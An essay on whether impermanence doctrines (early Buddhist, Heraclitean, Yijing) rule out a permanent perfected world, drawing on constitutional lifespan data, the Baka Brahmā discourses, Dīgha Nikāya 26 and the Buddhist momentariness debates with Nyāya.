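# Impermanence Doctrines and the Idea of a Permanent Perfected World

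## What would count as a permanent perfected world

Impermanence doctrines are teachings that no condition of the world is final. Three of the oldest come from early Buddhism, the Greek philosopher Heraclitus and the Yijing (or I Ching, the *Book of Changes*), a Chinese divination manual that became a Confucian classic. Yet people have long taken various orders to be permanent, or planned to make them so. Examples include a god's heaven, Plato's ideal city, the Han empire in China, the utopias of modern political writers and, most recently, institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Even if the doctrines were true, it isn't obvious what they would show about such orders. They might show that a permanent perfected world is contradictory, unlikely or undesirable. Or they might add nothing to what physicists say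 about entropy, that ordered things tend to run down.

Much depends on what "permanent" means, as the constitution of colonial Carolina illustrates. The Lords Proprietors, the colony's English owners, signed and sealed it in 1669. *Precepts for Colonial Government Set, 1669* (2016), from the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, describes a plan for an orderly feudal society of landed gentry, freemen, "leet-men" (something like serfs) and slaves, perhaps written by John Locke, then secretary to one of the Proprietors. The owners meant it to last, and they closed a shorter version of 1698, reproduced by the early-print collection Linguistic DNA, by declaring its forty-one articles "the Inviolable Form and Rule of Government of Carolina for Ever". By then they had already revised the constitution in 1682 and suspended it in 1690. Settlers resisted it, and according to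 EBSCO's *The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina* it was never ratified.

A perfected order is a social order that its designers or inhabitants believe needs no further improvement. Other people may have very good reasons to reject that judgement. For example, article 40 of the 1698 text gave every freeman "Absolute Power and Authority" over his slaves. Permanence is a separate property, since a tyranny that nobody admired would still be permanent if it could not be removed.

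### Four senses of "permanent"

The strictest sense is static permanence, in which nothing changes. The Proprietors never intended this, since they expected settlers to marry, die and fill new counties, and they provided for a new parliament every second November.

They wanted something closer to a steady state for Carolina's social classes, a condition that stays the same overall because new parts continually replace old ones. Under an earlier and longer version of the constitution, whoever inherited a noble title also took his predecessor's name and arms, and the children of leet-men became leet-men "to all Generations". The colony would still have the same class structure two centuries later, after all its original inhabitants had died.

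Ordinary legislation was to have a looser permanence, bounded variation, in which conditions vary only within fixed limits. Parliament could pass laws, but the drafters feared that accumulating laws would slowly shift the foundations of the government, so under the longer version every act lapsed automatically after a hundred years. The next article banned all comments and expositions on the constitution because the drafters thought commentary obscures. Modern drafters set limits more openly. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 puts human dignity and the federal structure beyond amendment. Such provisions have become more common. According to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, they appeared in 17% of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 and 27% of those enacted between 1945 and 1988.

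Weakest of all is procedural permanence, where only the rule for making changes stays fixed and everything else is open. The political scientists and lawyers who count constitutions rely on something like this idea. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, call a change an amendment if the people making it follow the existing constitution's own procedure, and a replacement if they don't. By that standard the United States constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because its framers ignored the procedure they had been working under. South Korea is the awkward case. Its six republics each brought a complete overhaul of the constitution, and each overhaul went through the amendment procedure of the constitution before it. Has South Korea had one constitutional order or several? Procedurally, one. In substance the question looks quite different.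 (Usually the two standards agree: across 92 attributes, Elkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, and only 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor.)

The same country can be permanent in one sense and changing in another, and whether it counts as permanent also depends on the level of description. A world state is the condition of the whole world at a time, described at a chosen level of detail, which might include every atom or only institutions and values. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2007, more than any other country, but according to Elkins and colleagues its regime stayed authoritarian throughout. Colombia had several changes of regime under a single constitution. Someone who describes only constitutional texts can therefore correctly call the Dominican Republic unstable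 and Colombia stable, while someone who describes only regimes can correctly say the reverse.

Let *s*(*t*) be the full state of the world at time *t*, down to the atoms, and let *D* be a description that keeps some facts about that state and discards the rest. An order lasts, at the level of *D*, for as long as *D*(*s*(*t*)) stays the same. Any change in *D*(*s*(*t*)) requires a change in *s*(*t*), but *s*(*t*) can change at every instant while *D*(*s*(*t*)) stays the same. Almost any world therefore counts as permanent if *D* records only whether it contains matter, but almost none does if *D* keeps enough detail. The claim that an order will or won't last forever has very little content until someone specifies *D*.

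Lasting for ever also differs from being impossible to leave. Probability theorists call a state absorbing if a system that enters it can never leave. The standard example is the extinction of a species. A steady state need not be absorbing, since a river that has renewed itself for ten thousand years can still dry up. An order might even, in principle, last for ever by luck, if it could always have ended but never did. Designers who promise permanence usually mean that their order is absorbing at the level of description they care about, so that people, buildings and statutes may change, but every arrangement they can reach still counts as the same order. Writers on AI often use a weaker notion, lock-in, meaning an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain.

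### Three claims about impermanence

"Nothing lasts" can express at least three claims:

- The claim of ending: every particular thing that depends on conditions will cease.
- The claim of no final state: whatever condition the world is in, it will later be in a different one.
- The practical claim: nobody should plan or live as if a condition will last for ever.

People slide easily from one to another, but each step needs a premise that the claims themselves don't supply.

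If the claim of ending is true, every official, courthouse and statute in a country will cease to exist. The country's institutions could still stay the same forever, because an exact successor could replace each thing as it goes, as happens in a steady state. If every conditioned thing ceased and nothing new arose, the world would also be in a final state, an empty one. The claim of ending therefore rules out a final state only if we add that something always arises after what has ceased, and that sooner or later it differs from what came before in a respect that the chosen description records.

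The reverse inference also fails, because a world without a final state can still contain something permanent. A world with one indestructible mountain and weather that never settles has no final state, but the mountain lasts forever. In a world that alternates endlessly between summer and winter, neither season is final, but the alternation is permanent and would satisfy a planner who had asked only for bounded variation.

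The practical claim needs premises about time and about value. If an order will end in a billion years, its end hardly affects how people should live under it now. But the practical claim could still hold if both of the other claims were false. Even if an order would last forever, the people living in it might have no way to tell, and treating it as temporary might be the cautious choice. The practical claim is not evidence of how much change is coming, even if people would live better by expecting change.

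### Four kinds of objection

Objections to a permanent order differ in strength as well as content. To call such an order incoherent is to say that its description contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Heraclitus* notes that if a river's waters ceased to flow, there would no longer be a river, only a lake or a dry streambed. A motionless river is therefore a contradiction, but a river that flows in a steady state is not. Similarly, proving that a motionless society is incoherent would not show that a society that keeps its form while its members come and go is incoherent.

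An order might be coherent but physically impossible because some law of nature excludes it. The usual candidate is the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease.

A permanent perfected world might also be possible but improbable. The evidence for this is historical, and it is unusually good for constitutions. In a 2007 study, Elkins and colleagues counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Later constitutions had replaced 518 of these, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions will not last twenty years, and a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, put the median lifespan at nineteen years. A constitution meant to last forever therefore has poor odds, but the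 odds vary with design. The 2007 study traced most replacements to executives who wanted more power than the constitution gave them, often in wars and other crises. It also found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend and when the public has helped to make them, so good design could add decades. A founder who wanted a constitution to last might give up some kinds of permanence for the sake of others, because a text that nobody can adapt dates quickly. Germany's constitution of 1871, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

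The remaining objection is that a permanent order would be undesirable. Thomas Jefferson held a view of this kind. According to Elkins's summary in *well constituted constitutions* (University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, 2007), Jefferson thought that the dead should not rule the living, and that constitutions should therefore expire frequently. His argument doesn't depend on constitutions decaying. It matters most if they can endure, because there is no need to set an expiry date for a constitution that is about to collapse.

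An incoherent order is also impossible, and an impossible order will never exist, but the reverse inferences don't hold. A thousand failed constitutions would not prove that a permanent one is impossible, and a law of physics that ruled out a permanent order would not make the idea self-contradictory. None of this settles whether anyone should want such an order.

### The three traditions

The Buddha taught in India roughly 2,500 years ago, and the Theravada school, which still recites his discourses in Pali, has handed down the version of his teaching most relevant here. The Pali word for impermanence is *anicca*. *The Three Basic Facts of Existence I* (Nyanaponika, Piyadassi and colleagues, 1981) explains it as a mark of everything conditioned, meaning everything, living or not, that arises from causes and depends on them. The Buddha applied it chiefly to persons, whom he analysed into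 five changing groups of processes: material form, feeling, perception, mental formations and consciousness. The causes of these are also impermanent. The rule does not cover the unconditioned, chiefly nirvana. In the translation printed there, the Buddha's last words to his disciples were "Impermanent, subject to change, are component things. Strive on with heedfulness!" The first sentence is close to the claim of ending and the second adds practical advice, but neither amounts to the claim of no final state.

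Heraclitus lived in Ephesus, on the coast of what is now Turkey, and was active around 500 BCE. He is said to have written a single book and left it in the temple of Artemis. Just over a hundred fragments survive, quoted by later authors. Heraclitus thought that change mainly affects the material things are made of. In the river fragment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts as genuine, fresh waters keep flowing over people who step into "rivers staying the same". Another fragment describes the world-order as a fire that always was and always will be, "kindling in measures and being quenched in measures". This appears to describe a steady state with bounded variation, and Heraclitus expected it to last forever.

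The Yijing grew in layers, dated here from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chinese Philosophy of Change (Yijing)*. The oldest layer consists of 64 hexagrams, figures of six lines, each either whole (yang) or broken (yin), which tradition credits to a mythical figure, Fu Xi. Next came short oracular statements on the hexagrams and their lines, which tradition places in the 11th century BCE. Commentaries known as the Ten Wings followed between the 5th and 2nd centuries BCE, and by 125 BCE the layers formed one book. Each hexagram pictures a situation in nature or human affairs, and these situations are what change. In the Great Commentary, one of the Ten Wings, strong and weak lines "displace each other" (James Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project) and so produce the changes. The second part of that commentary, *xi ci xia*, adds that when one series of changes has run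 its course another follows, and that a change which finds free course "will continue long". The doctrine also includes constancy, which a later text from the Eastern Han period (25–220 CE) lists as one of three meanings of the word "change".

### What a doctrine would have to add

Anyone who watches for long enough will see rulers die, houses fall and constitutions lapse. A person could conclude from the figures on constitutions, without any philosophy, that the next one probably won't last a century. If an impermanence doctrine only generalises from cases like these, it supports the claim that a permanent perfected world is improbable, but not that it is impossible. It is also weak against a utopian who founds an order unlike any earlier one, because they can always answer that the earlier failures were of something else.

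The test for each doctrine is therefore whether it gives a reason that observing decay alone would not give. An argument from what it means to depend on conditions might pass, because it would apply to cases that nobody has watched to the end. An account of which things must change so that others can last might also pass, as might a reason to think that clinging to a condition does harm even while the condition lasts. Carolina is too easy a case, since people saw its constitution fail. A heaven that has outlasted everyone who might have seen it decay is a much harder case, and early Buddhists addressed it directly.

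## The god who thought his heaven was eternal: the early Buddhist argument

Baka is a Brahmā, one of the high gods of Buddhist cosmology, and he governs a heaven and a thousand worlds below it. His meeting with the Buddha appears in two discourses of the Pali canon, Saṃyutta Nikāya 6.4 and Majjhima Nikāya 49. In both, Baka believes that his heaven is permanent and complete, that nobody there is born, ages or dies, and that there is no "escape" beyond it, meaning no better state to reach. The Buddha reads this thought from a grove in northern India, travels to the heaven as quickly as a man bends his arm, and tells Baka that he is mistaken.

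Baka makes two separate claims, that his heaven will last and that nothing surpasses it, and the Buddha denies both. In dhamma.gift's *Brahmanimantanikasutta*, an annotated English version of the Majjhima discourse, Baka appeals to ascetics of earlier ages, who practised for as long as the Buddha has been alive and would have known of anything beyond. Māra, the tempter of Buddhist legend, speaks through a member of Baka's court and recommends obedience, saying that people who praised Brahmā in the past had better rebirths. The Buddha names three heavens that Baka cannot see. Baka once lived in one of them and died there before appearing in his present heaven. "Because you have dwelt here long, your memory of that has lapsed," the Buddha tells him. Baka then tries and fails to vanish from the Buddha's sight, after which the Buddha vanishes, leaving only his voice.

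The Saṃyutta version, in dhamma.gift's *Brahma Baka*, is more of a dispute about numbers. Baka boasts in verse that he is one of seventy-two who earned their place by merit and have passed "beyond birth and aging". The Buddha puts his lifespan at a hundred thousand nirabbudas (a nirabbuda is an enormous unit in Indian reckoning) and calls this short. He also recounts good deeds from Baka's earlier lives, such as giving water to people suffering in the heat and rescuing a ship on the Ganges from a serpent spirit. Baka concedes that the Buddha knows more than he does.

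According to later commentators, Baka mastered deep meditation as a human being and was reborn in a heaven where life lasts five hundred aeons. He then passed through heavens with lifespans of sixty-four and eight aeons before reaching his present one, where life lasts a single aeon. At first he remembered the 572 aeons he had spent in the three better heavens, but over time he forgot them and came to believe that his present heaven was eternal. The encounter also survives in Chinese, in Dharma Pearls' *Brahmā's Invitation to the Buddha*, so it isn't unique to the Pali tradition.

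### What Baka gets wrong

Baka remembers an immense stretch of time but no beginning, and he concludes that his heaven will never end. But until the aeon ended, a god in a heaven that lasts one aeon would have the same memories as a god in an eternal heaven. A long past is some evidence that a condition will continue for a while, but it is very poor evidence that the condition will continue forever, and even worse evidence if the observer has forgotten how he got there.

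His boast also counts against him. If the seventy-two reached the heaven by merit, their life there had a beginning and a cause, so Baka's real position is that something can begin and then never end. This position is consistent, and the founder of any permanent order has to hold it, since founders can hardly claim that their order has always existed.

The Buddha refutes Baka mostly with facts that only a Buddha could know, so a sceptical reader might learn from the story only that gods shouldn't trust their memories too much. The gods in Aṅguttara Nikāya 4.33 are a more instructive case. They too have lived for ages in divine palaces and believe they are permanent. When they hear the Buddha teach how personal existence originates and ceases, they are frightened, like animals that hear a lion roar. "It seems that we are impermanent," they say in dhamma.gift's *The Book of the Fours*. The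 same scene appears in Pure Dhamma's *SN 22.78 The Lion*, where the Buddha teaches the origin and ending of each of the five groups of processes that make up a person. These gods infer their impermanence from the teaching that their bodies and minds depend on conditions, without being shown a dead god or reminded of a forgotten life.

### From dependence to ending

The reasoning that frightens them can be reconstructed in four steps:

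1. Whatever arises does so because certain conditions hold, and it lasts only while they hold.
2. Those conditions have arisen too, so they depend on further conditions.
3. Nothing that has arisen therefore lasts by its own power, and neither does anything that supports it.
4. So whatever has arisen will cease.

The canon usually gives the conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Koṇḍañña, the first disciple to understand the teaching, sums it up by saying that whatever is subject to arising is subject to ceasing (Saṃyutta Nikāya 56.11). In one English translation of the *Dīgha Nikāya*, the collection of long discourses, the more advanced monks compose themselves after the Buddha's death with the thought "Impermanent are all component things!" and ask how these could fail to dissolve.

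According to an article on Buddhist cosmology at BuddhaSasana, attainments in meditation lead to rebirth in the higher heavens, while good conduct leads to rebirth as a human or in the lower heavens. Baka's life in heaven is therefore the result of something he did, and in Buddhist thinking such results run out. This argument differs in kind from a list of fallen cities because the gods can follow it without having seen a heaven end.

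Aṅguttara Nikāya 3.47 gives three marks of a conditioned thing: people can discern its arising, its vanishing, and its alteration while it persists. The unconditioned has none of these marks. The third matters most for anyone planning a lasting order, because even a city that stands for a thousand years may be altering throughout. But the marks don't specify how much a thing alters. They apply both to a city that replaces its bricks but keeps its laws and to one that abandons its laws.

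### Why the impermanent is unsatisfactory

Buddhists also infer *dukkha*, which translators render as suffering or unsatisfactoriness, from impermanence. In Saṃyutta Nikāya 22.59 the Buddha asks five disciples whether the body is permanent or impermanent, and they reply that it is impermanent. He asks whether what is impermanent is painful or pleasant, and they reply that it is painful. He then asks the same questions about each of the other four groups of processes.

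Taken literally, the second answer looks false. People are glad that a toothache is impermanent, and they enjoy holidays that they know will end. The step is more plausible if *dukkha* means that a thing can't give lasting satisfaction, however pleasant it is now. The frightened gods were very happy until the Buddha spoke, and they became upset because they had been counting on their happiness to continue.

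On this reading, the inference needs a premise about what people want. Anyone who wants a condition to last forever will, almost by definition, find every impermanent condition unsatisfactory. Someone content with three good centuries has less reason to worry, though a Buddhist will probably doubt that many such people exist. In the notes at dhamma.gift, Baka stands for existence and Māra, who speaks up for him, stands for craving, and their alliance means that a thirst for continued existence lies beneath every affirmation of the world. That may be right, but it is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

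The step to *dukkha* therefore supports the practical claim that nobody should live as if a condition will last forever, even if it is excellent while it lasts. It doesn't imply that such a condition is bad.

### A perfect city and a perfect age

The canon's accounts of ideal societies support this. When the Buddha is about to die at Kusinārā, his attendant Ānanda complains that the place is only a little hamlet. In Reading Faithfully's *Dīgha Nikāya 17*, the Buddha tells him not to call it that and says it was once Kusāvatī, the capital of King Mahāsudassana, who ruled in all four directions and made his country stable. According to Gethin's summary of the discourse in *Mythology as Meditation* (2006), the king, who was the Buddha in a distant previous life, had fabulous possessions, built a palace, entered it and eventually died.

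The death scene is about attachment. In an older translation of the *Dīgha Nikāya*, the queen reminds her husband of his eighty-four thousand cities and urges him, "Set thy heart on these". He asks her to say instead, "Cast away desire for these", because dying full of longing is painful. After his death he goes to a Brahma heaven, which, given Baka's experience, is probably not permanent either. The Buddha closes by asking Ānanda to see how all those things have passed away and changed. He offers no explanation for the city's disappearance, such as injustice or bad planning.

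Dīgha Nikāya 26 explains a decline in some detail. Bretfeld (2025), in *The Dīgha Nikāya*, introduces Maurice Walshe's translation of the main part. Seven generations of "wheel-turning monarchs", righteous kings whose authority a celestial wheel confirms, govern a people who live for eighty thousand years. Tan (2008) explains in *Cakka,vatti Sīha,nāda Sutta* that the wheel appears to a new king only when he has shown virtuous conduct of his own, so it doesn't pass from father to son. The eighth king rules by his own ideas. When things go badly, he consults his ministers, who still know the old duties, but he follows only part of their advice. He provides guards and protection but gives no property to the needy.

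Poverty spreads and leads to theft. At first the king gives thieves money, but this encourages others to steal, so he starts beheading thieves. Thieves respond by arming themselves and killing their victims. Lying, slander, adultery and greed follow, and at each stage people live shorter lives, from eighty thousand years to forty thousand, then twenty thousand, and eventually ten years. At the lowest point, people mistake one another for wild animals and spend seven days killing each other with swords. Some hide in forests and mountains. When they come out, they are delighted to find one another alive, and they agree to stop killing. Their children live to twenty, their grandchildren to forty, and after more generations people again live for eighty thousand years.

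In that future age eighty-four thousand cities will fill the continent, with villages a cock's flight apart. A new wheel-turning king, Saṅkha, will rule, and Metteyya (Maitreya in Sanskrit), the next Buddha, will teach. Three afflictions will remain, which Walshe translates as "greed, fasting, and old age". According to a note in his translation, this means that people will die only from eating too much or too little, or from age. So the best society in the canon still contains ageing and death, and Saṅkha will give away his palace and leave it to become a monk, which he values more.

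The worst age doesn't last either. The survivors recover without help from a Buddha, since Metteyya arrives only much later. Bretfeld infers from this that the authors thought some basic ethics innate in human beings. He describes morality in this world as oscillating between zero and a hundred per cent. But the larger pattern is quite stable, because lifespans vary between ten years and eighty thousand years, and the same kinds of conduct lengthen or shorten them each time.

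Something similar is true of the heavens. A note to Baka's story at dhamma.gift, drawing on the first discourse of the Dīgha Nikāya, explains how a Brahmā comes to believe he is the creator. Worlds dissolve and later re-form, and one especially meritorious being is the first to reach the new Brahma heaven. When others arrive, he imagines that he created them. Each such ruler is wrong to think himself permanent, but others keep taking up the position. Described coarsely enough, early Buddhist cosmology is therefore a case of bounded variation, in which every particular heaven and golden age ends while the range of possible conditions stays the same.

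### Collins on Buddhist utopias

Steven Collins, a scholar of Pali Buddhism, made the fullest study of these ideal worlds in *Nirvana and Other Buddhist Felicities* (1998). According to Gethin (*Steven Collins 1951–2018*, 2021), Collins wanted to know how a vision of happiness that recommends asceticism could inspire whole civilisations. Part of his answer is that it also offered many lesser kinds of happiness. In a Times Higher Education review, *Buddha's many paths to happiness* (1998), Damien Keown lists the five Western categories under which Collins sorted them: the Land of Cockayne (a country of effortless plenty), Arcadia, the Perfect Moral Commonwealth, the Millennium and Utopia proper.

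Collins thought that the wheel-turning king comes closest to a social utopia. In a passage quoted in McDermott's review of *Nirvana and Other Buddhist Felicities*, Collins writes that such a king "maximizes mundane felicity for all" and makes nirvana possible for some. On this view, a society is good partly because it lets people leave it for nirvana, which most Western designers of utopias would consider a defect. Collins called nirvana a "closure marker", the point at which Buddhist stories about happiness can properly end, and none of the cities or heavens gives them such an ending.

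He also found the story of decline and recovery funny. In his view, it makes life in time, good or bad, look "slightly absurd" and timeless nirvana look "the only serious thing in the long run", so some listeners might feel detached from life in time. Some details support this reading. Girls in the future golden age will marry at five hundred, and the continent will be as crowded as Avīci, a name that later Buddhists gave to the lowest hell. The monks also hear the same lesson on meditation before and after the story.

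McDermott notes that Collins and Richard Gombrich recognised comedy and satire in passages where other interpreters had not. Tan quotes Collins's reading with approval, but thinks that Buddhists composed the discourse late, probably under the emperor Asoka in the third century BCE, as a memorandum on good government. Bretfeld likewise thinks its main point is that political failure caused the moral collapse. The discourse carefully traces the disaster to a failure to relieve poverty, which would be hard to explain if its author thought government didn't matter. But an author could advise a king to keep his people prosperous for as long as possible while doubting that any king could do it for ever, and the advice may be more persuasive if it doesn't promise permanence.

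### Must the conditions fail?

The eighth king is also a problem for the argument from dependence. The order depended on his conduct, and his conduct failed. But Bretfeld points out that the story doesn't explain why he refused to follow his ancestors, and the seven kings before him had ruled well enough. Nothing in the story requires that the order would still have ended if he had listened to his ministers.

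The same gap appears between the third and fourth steps of the argument. In Saṃyutta Nikāya 12.67 Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, compares consciousness and the mind-and-body on which it depends to two sheaves of reeds leaning against each other. If someone removes either sheaf, the other falls. But they could lean there indefinitely if nobody touched them. More formally, suppose that a thing *x* exists at a time *t* only if all its conditions exist at *t*. A world in which those conditions come together once and then exist at every later time satisfies that rule. Dependence therefore shows that *x* would end if its conditions failed, but not that they will fail.

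In *(Catukka) Sīha Sutta* (Tan, 2009), his commentary on the frightened gods, Tan argues more directly that whatever really exists must exist in time and is therefore impermanent. But something could exist in time and never end, if it existed at every moment from now on. If "impermanent" just means "in time", the conclusion is true by definition and doesn't imply that the gods will die.

The doctrine of karma would complete the argument in Baka's case. If finite merit leads to a finite stay in heaven, his stay must end. But that premise doesn't obviously apply to cities, which can renew what they live on. Farmers plant again each year, and in the story of the wheel-turning kings each new ruler has to earn the wheel himself.

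Time might instead close the gap between "could fail" and "will fail", since what can fail usually does if it has enough chances. Suppose that each royal succession has a one in a hundred chance of producing a bad king. The order's chance of surviving *n* successions is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below a half at the sixty-ninth succession and keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk starts at one in a hundred and each good king halves it for the next succession, the order has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. So "could fail" becomes "will almost certainly fail" only if the hazard rate, the chance of ending in each period given survival so far, doesn't shrink towards zero fast enough. Whether it does is an empirical question about the particular order.

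The strongest reply available to a Buddhist starts from the fact that the order arose. If all its conditions had always been in place, it would always have existed, so they must have come together at some point. Nothing about them individually requires them to stay together. A founder may add a safeguard, such as a constitution, an army or even a god, but the safeguard also arose from conditions and so needs safeguarding itself. Adding more safeguards never produces one that depends on nothing. Baka, for example, has power over a thousand worlds but can't secure his own place in heaven.

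The argument shows that no order that needs upkeep can guarantee its own upkeep, however well its founders designed it. The collapse of earlier orders wouldn't have established this. But the argument doesn't show that the upkeep will stop, and it doesn't cover absorbing states that need no upkeep, such as the extinction of a species, which persists after all its causes have gone. A Buddhist can fairly answer that extinction is an absence, whereas the argument concerns things. Much then depends on whether a proposed order is more like an extinction or more like a city, which people have to keep feeding and governing, and most perfected orders are plainly like cities.

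Analysis supports the claim that conditioned things have no guarantee of lasting, and observation supports the claim that their conditions do in fact cease. The appeal to observation is explicit in the early texts, where the three marks of the conditioned are things that people can discern, and the Buddha asks Ānanda to look at what became of Kusāvatī. Some later Buddhist philosophers went further and tried to prove that whatever exists can't last beyond a single instant.

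## Buddhist momentariness, and what Buddhists allowed to last

The early discourses treat some things as longer-lasting than others. In one that Nyanaponika and colleagues include, the Buddha says that an untaught person who insists on finding a self would do better to pick the body than the mind, because a body visibly continues for fifty or a hundred years, while thoughts arise and cease day and night. Later Buddhists dropped this contrast in their theory of momentariness, holding that bodies, stones and city walls also last only an instant before a near-identical successor replaces each of them, too quickly for anyone to notice.

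The theory divides phenomena, not time itself, into moments, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vasubandhu* compares these momentary phenomena to film stills that look like one moving picture and to a line of ants that looks like a brown stripe on the ground. If anyone could prove the theory, that would seem to complete the argument from dependence, which showed that conditioned things can cease but not that they will.

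### Destruction without a cause

Vasubandhu, who lived in the fourth or fifth century CE, argued for momentariness in his commentary on the *Treasury of the Abhidharma*, a survey of Buddhist scholastic doctrine. He does so while discussing what a bodily action is. Some Buddhists thought that raising a hand is a movement. Vasubandhu replies that a conditioned thing perishes in the same place where it arises (translated by Zrenner, 2022, in *Vijñapti, Avijñapti, and Avijñaptirūpa in the Sphuṭārthābhidharmakośavyākhyā*). Nothing lasts long enough to get from one place to another, so strictly speaking nothing moves. A rising hand is a series of hands, each slightly higher than the one before.

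His opponents here believed in a real person over and above the five groups of processes. They point out that his reply works only if everything is momentary, which he has yet to show. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every effect is something real.
2. The destruction of a thing is only its non-existence, and non-existence isn't something real.
3. So destruction isn't an effect, and nothing causes it.
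4. A thing that perishes without an outside cause perishes by its own nature.
5. A thing's nature can't change, so whatever perishes by nature perishes as soon as it exists.

The last step relies on Vasubandhu's view that a thing can't become different, because it would then have to differ from itself. On this view, when a green mango turns yellow, one mango has replaced another. Likewise, a pot that was durable on Monday can't become perishable on Tuesday. So anything that perishes must be perishable from the start, and it perishes as soon as it arises because nothing about it has to change first.

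Vasubandhu denies that people see fire destroy wood. He says they see only wood, then fire, then no wood. They would also see this if the wood had been perishing by itself at every instant and the fire had merely stopped more wood from arising. He compares this to wind blowing out a lamp flame and a hand silencing a ringing bell. Each instant of flame or sound was about to vanish anyway, and the wind or the hand prevents the next one.

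In the eighth century, Shantarakshita and Kamalashila refined the claim that destruction has no cause in *The Tattvasangraha*. They allowed that "destruction" can refer to a momentary thing itself, which has a cause like anything else. Only annihilation, the mere absence of the thing, has no cause. A Buddhist can therefore accept that a hammer does something to a pot, since it causes the shards even if it doesn't cause the pot's absence.

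The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) grants that absences may be less real than potsherds but finds the rest of the argument unconvincing. If hammers turn pots into potsherds, a sceptic can say that things perish in just this way, lasting until something turns them into something else. An undisturbed pot could then last a very long time. The fourth step also has a problem. If an absence can't be an effect at all, it can't be an effect of the pot's own nature either, so denying that destruction has a cause gives no reason to think it happens immediately.

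### The seed in the granary

Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of the sixth or seventh century, inherited this argument and found a better one. He held that a thing is real only if it has causal powers, which fictions such as a rabbit's horns lack. Suppose that something exists permanently and never changes. If it produces all its effects at once, it has no effects left to produce afterwards, so by his test it no longer exists. If it produces them one after another, something must explain why it produces a given effect today and not yesterday. The thing itself can't explain this, because it was the same on both days.

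Ratnakīrti, who taught at Vikramaśīla monastery in the eleventh century, set out the argument in its most orderly form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti* explains it with a seed that a farmer stores in a granary and later sows. The seed in the ground produces a sprout, but the seed in the granary doesn't. Ratnakīrti assumes that a thing's power to produce an effect is part of what makes it that thing, and that people can know of this power only by observing the effect. He concludes that the sown seed and the stored seed are different things, though most people would say they are the same seed.

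By the same reasoning, any two neighbouring moments of the seed are distinct. If the seed had been able to produce the sprout an instant earlier, the sprout would have appeared then. The stored seed must also be producing something all winter, since otherwise it wouldn't exist. Each momentary seed produces the next, so the seed survives the winter only as a series.

Buddhists also used this reasoning against a permanent creator. Vasubandhu had asked why a God whose unchanging nature is to create a certain tree would wait to create it. Anyone who based a permanent order on an unchanging ruler who acts at particular times would have to answer that question.

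### The Nyāya replies

The philosophers of Nyāya, a Hindu school known for logic and its realism about ordinary objects, argued against the theory for centuries. One of their arguments was that when someone sees a jar and thinks "this is the jar I saw yesterday", they judge the past and present jars to be one thing, and such judgements are usually reliable. Buddhists answered that people also recognise "the same" hair after it has grown back from a shave, and "the same" lamp flame after it has burned all night on fresh oil. They concluded that people can't tell from recognition alone whether they are seeing one lasting thing or a series of close likenesses.

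The reply keeps some of its force despite that answer, because people have other evidence that the hair and the flame are exceptions, such as clippings on the floor or a falling level of oil. The *Nyāyasūtra*, the school's founding text, makes a similar argument. Bodies visibly grow and waste away, so it is reasonable to think that they are constantly renewed. Nobody observes anything similar in a crystal, so we need not assume that crystals follow the same rule.

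Another reply appeals to auxiliary causes. According to Wisdom Library's *Nyayakusumanjali of Udayana (study)*, Udayana, the last great Nyāya critic of momentariness, says that a seed in a basket fails to sprout only because the other causes are missing. As Usha (2026) puts it, a seed's nature is to sprout when soil and water are present. That same nature explains why it doesn't sprout when they are absent, so the seed doesn't need to lose one nature and acquire another. Wisdom Library's *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* adds that if the same seed can be productive in one place and unproductive in another without contradiction, it is hard to see why it can't be productive at one time and unproductive at another.

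According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ratnakīrti*, Ratnakīrti responds that people who call the stored seed "capable" of sprouting are speaking metaphorically. Dharmakīrti's followers went further and argued that if the seed stays the same and only the soil and water are new, then the soil and water are the real cause of the sprout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this argument as fairly reasonable. An epidemiologist would likewise discount factors that had been constant for years before an outbreak and look for a recent change.

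But the epidemiologist is explaining the outbreak's timing, and constant factors can still be causes. A dropped lamp explains why a town built of dry timber burned on a particular night, but the town wouldn't have burned if its houses had been stone. Likewise, soil and water don't produce a sprout without a seed.

Auxiliary causes are also a problem for the Buddhists themselves. If a seed, soil and water each exist for only an instant, none has time to affect the others. The soil and water can't improve a momentary seed any more than they could a permanent one. Without their help, according to an objection that Wisdom Library reports, "we shall have the same seed-series and not the dissimilar sprout". In Wisdom Library's summary, Ratnakīrti answered that earlier causes eventually produce a special seed-moment, which produces both the surrounding conditions and the shoot. Hayashi's *Can Flux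 Bring About Flux?* (2017) examines this answer and an earlier one from Shantarakshita and concludes that both fail, but suggests how a Buddhist might still save the doctrine.

Udayana received no Buddhist response because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buddhist institutions in India dissolved after the eleventh century, not because he had won his opponents over. The argument from the seed is better than the argument from destruction, but it works only for someone who thinks that a thing has no powers except those it is exercising now. Anyone who thinks that salt is soluble even while it sits in a dry jar has a reason to reject the argument.

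### A series can go on without its members

Suppose, though, that the proofs succeed. Every official, courtroom and habit of obedience then lasts for an instant, and a social order is a series of momentary stages. The order ends only if some stage has no successor of the right kind. Momentariness implies that every stage ceases, but not that any stage lacks such a successor, just as every whole number is finite although there is no last whole number. Inferring that the order must end confuses "each stage has a time by which it is gone" with "there is a time by which every stage is gone".

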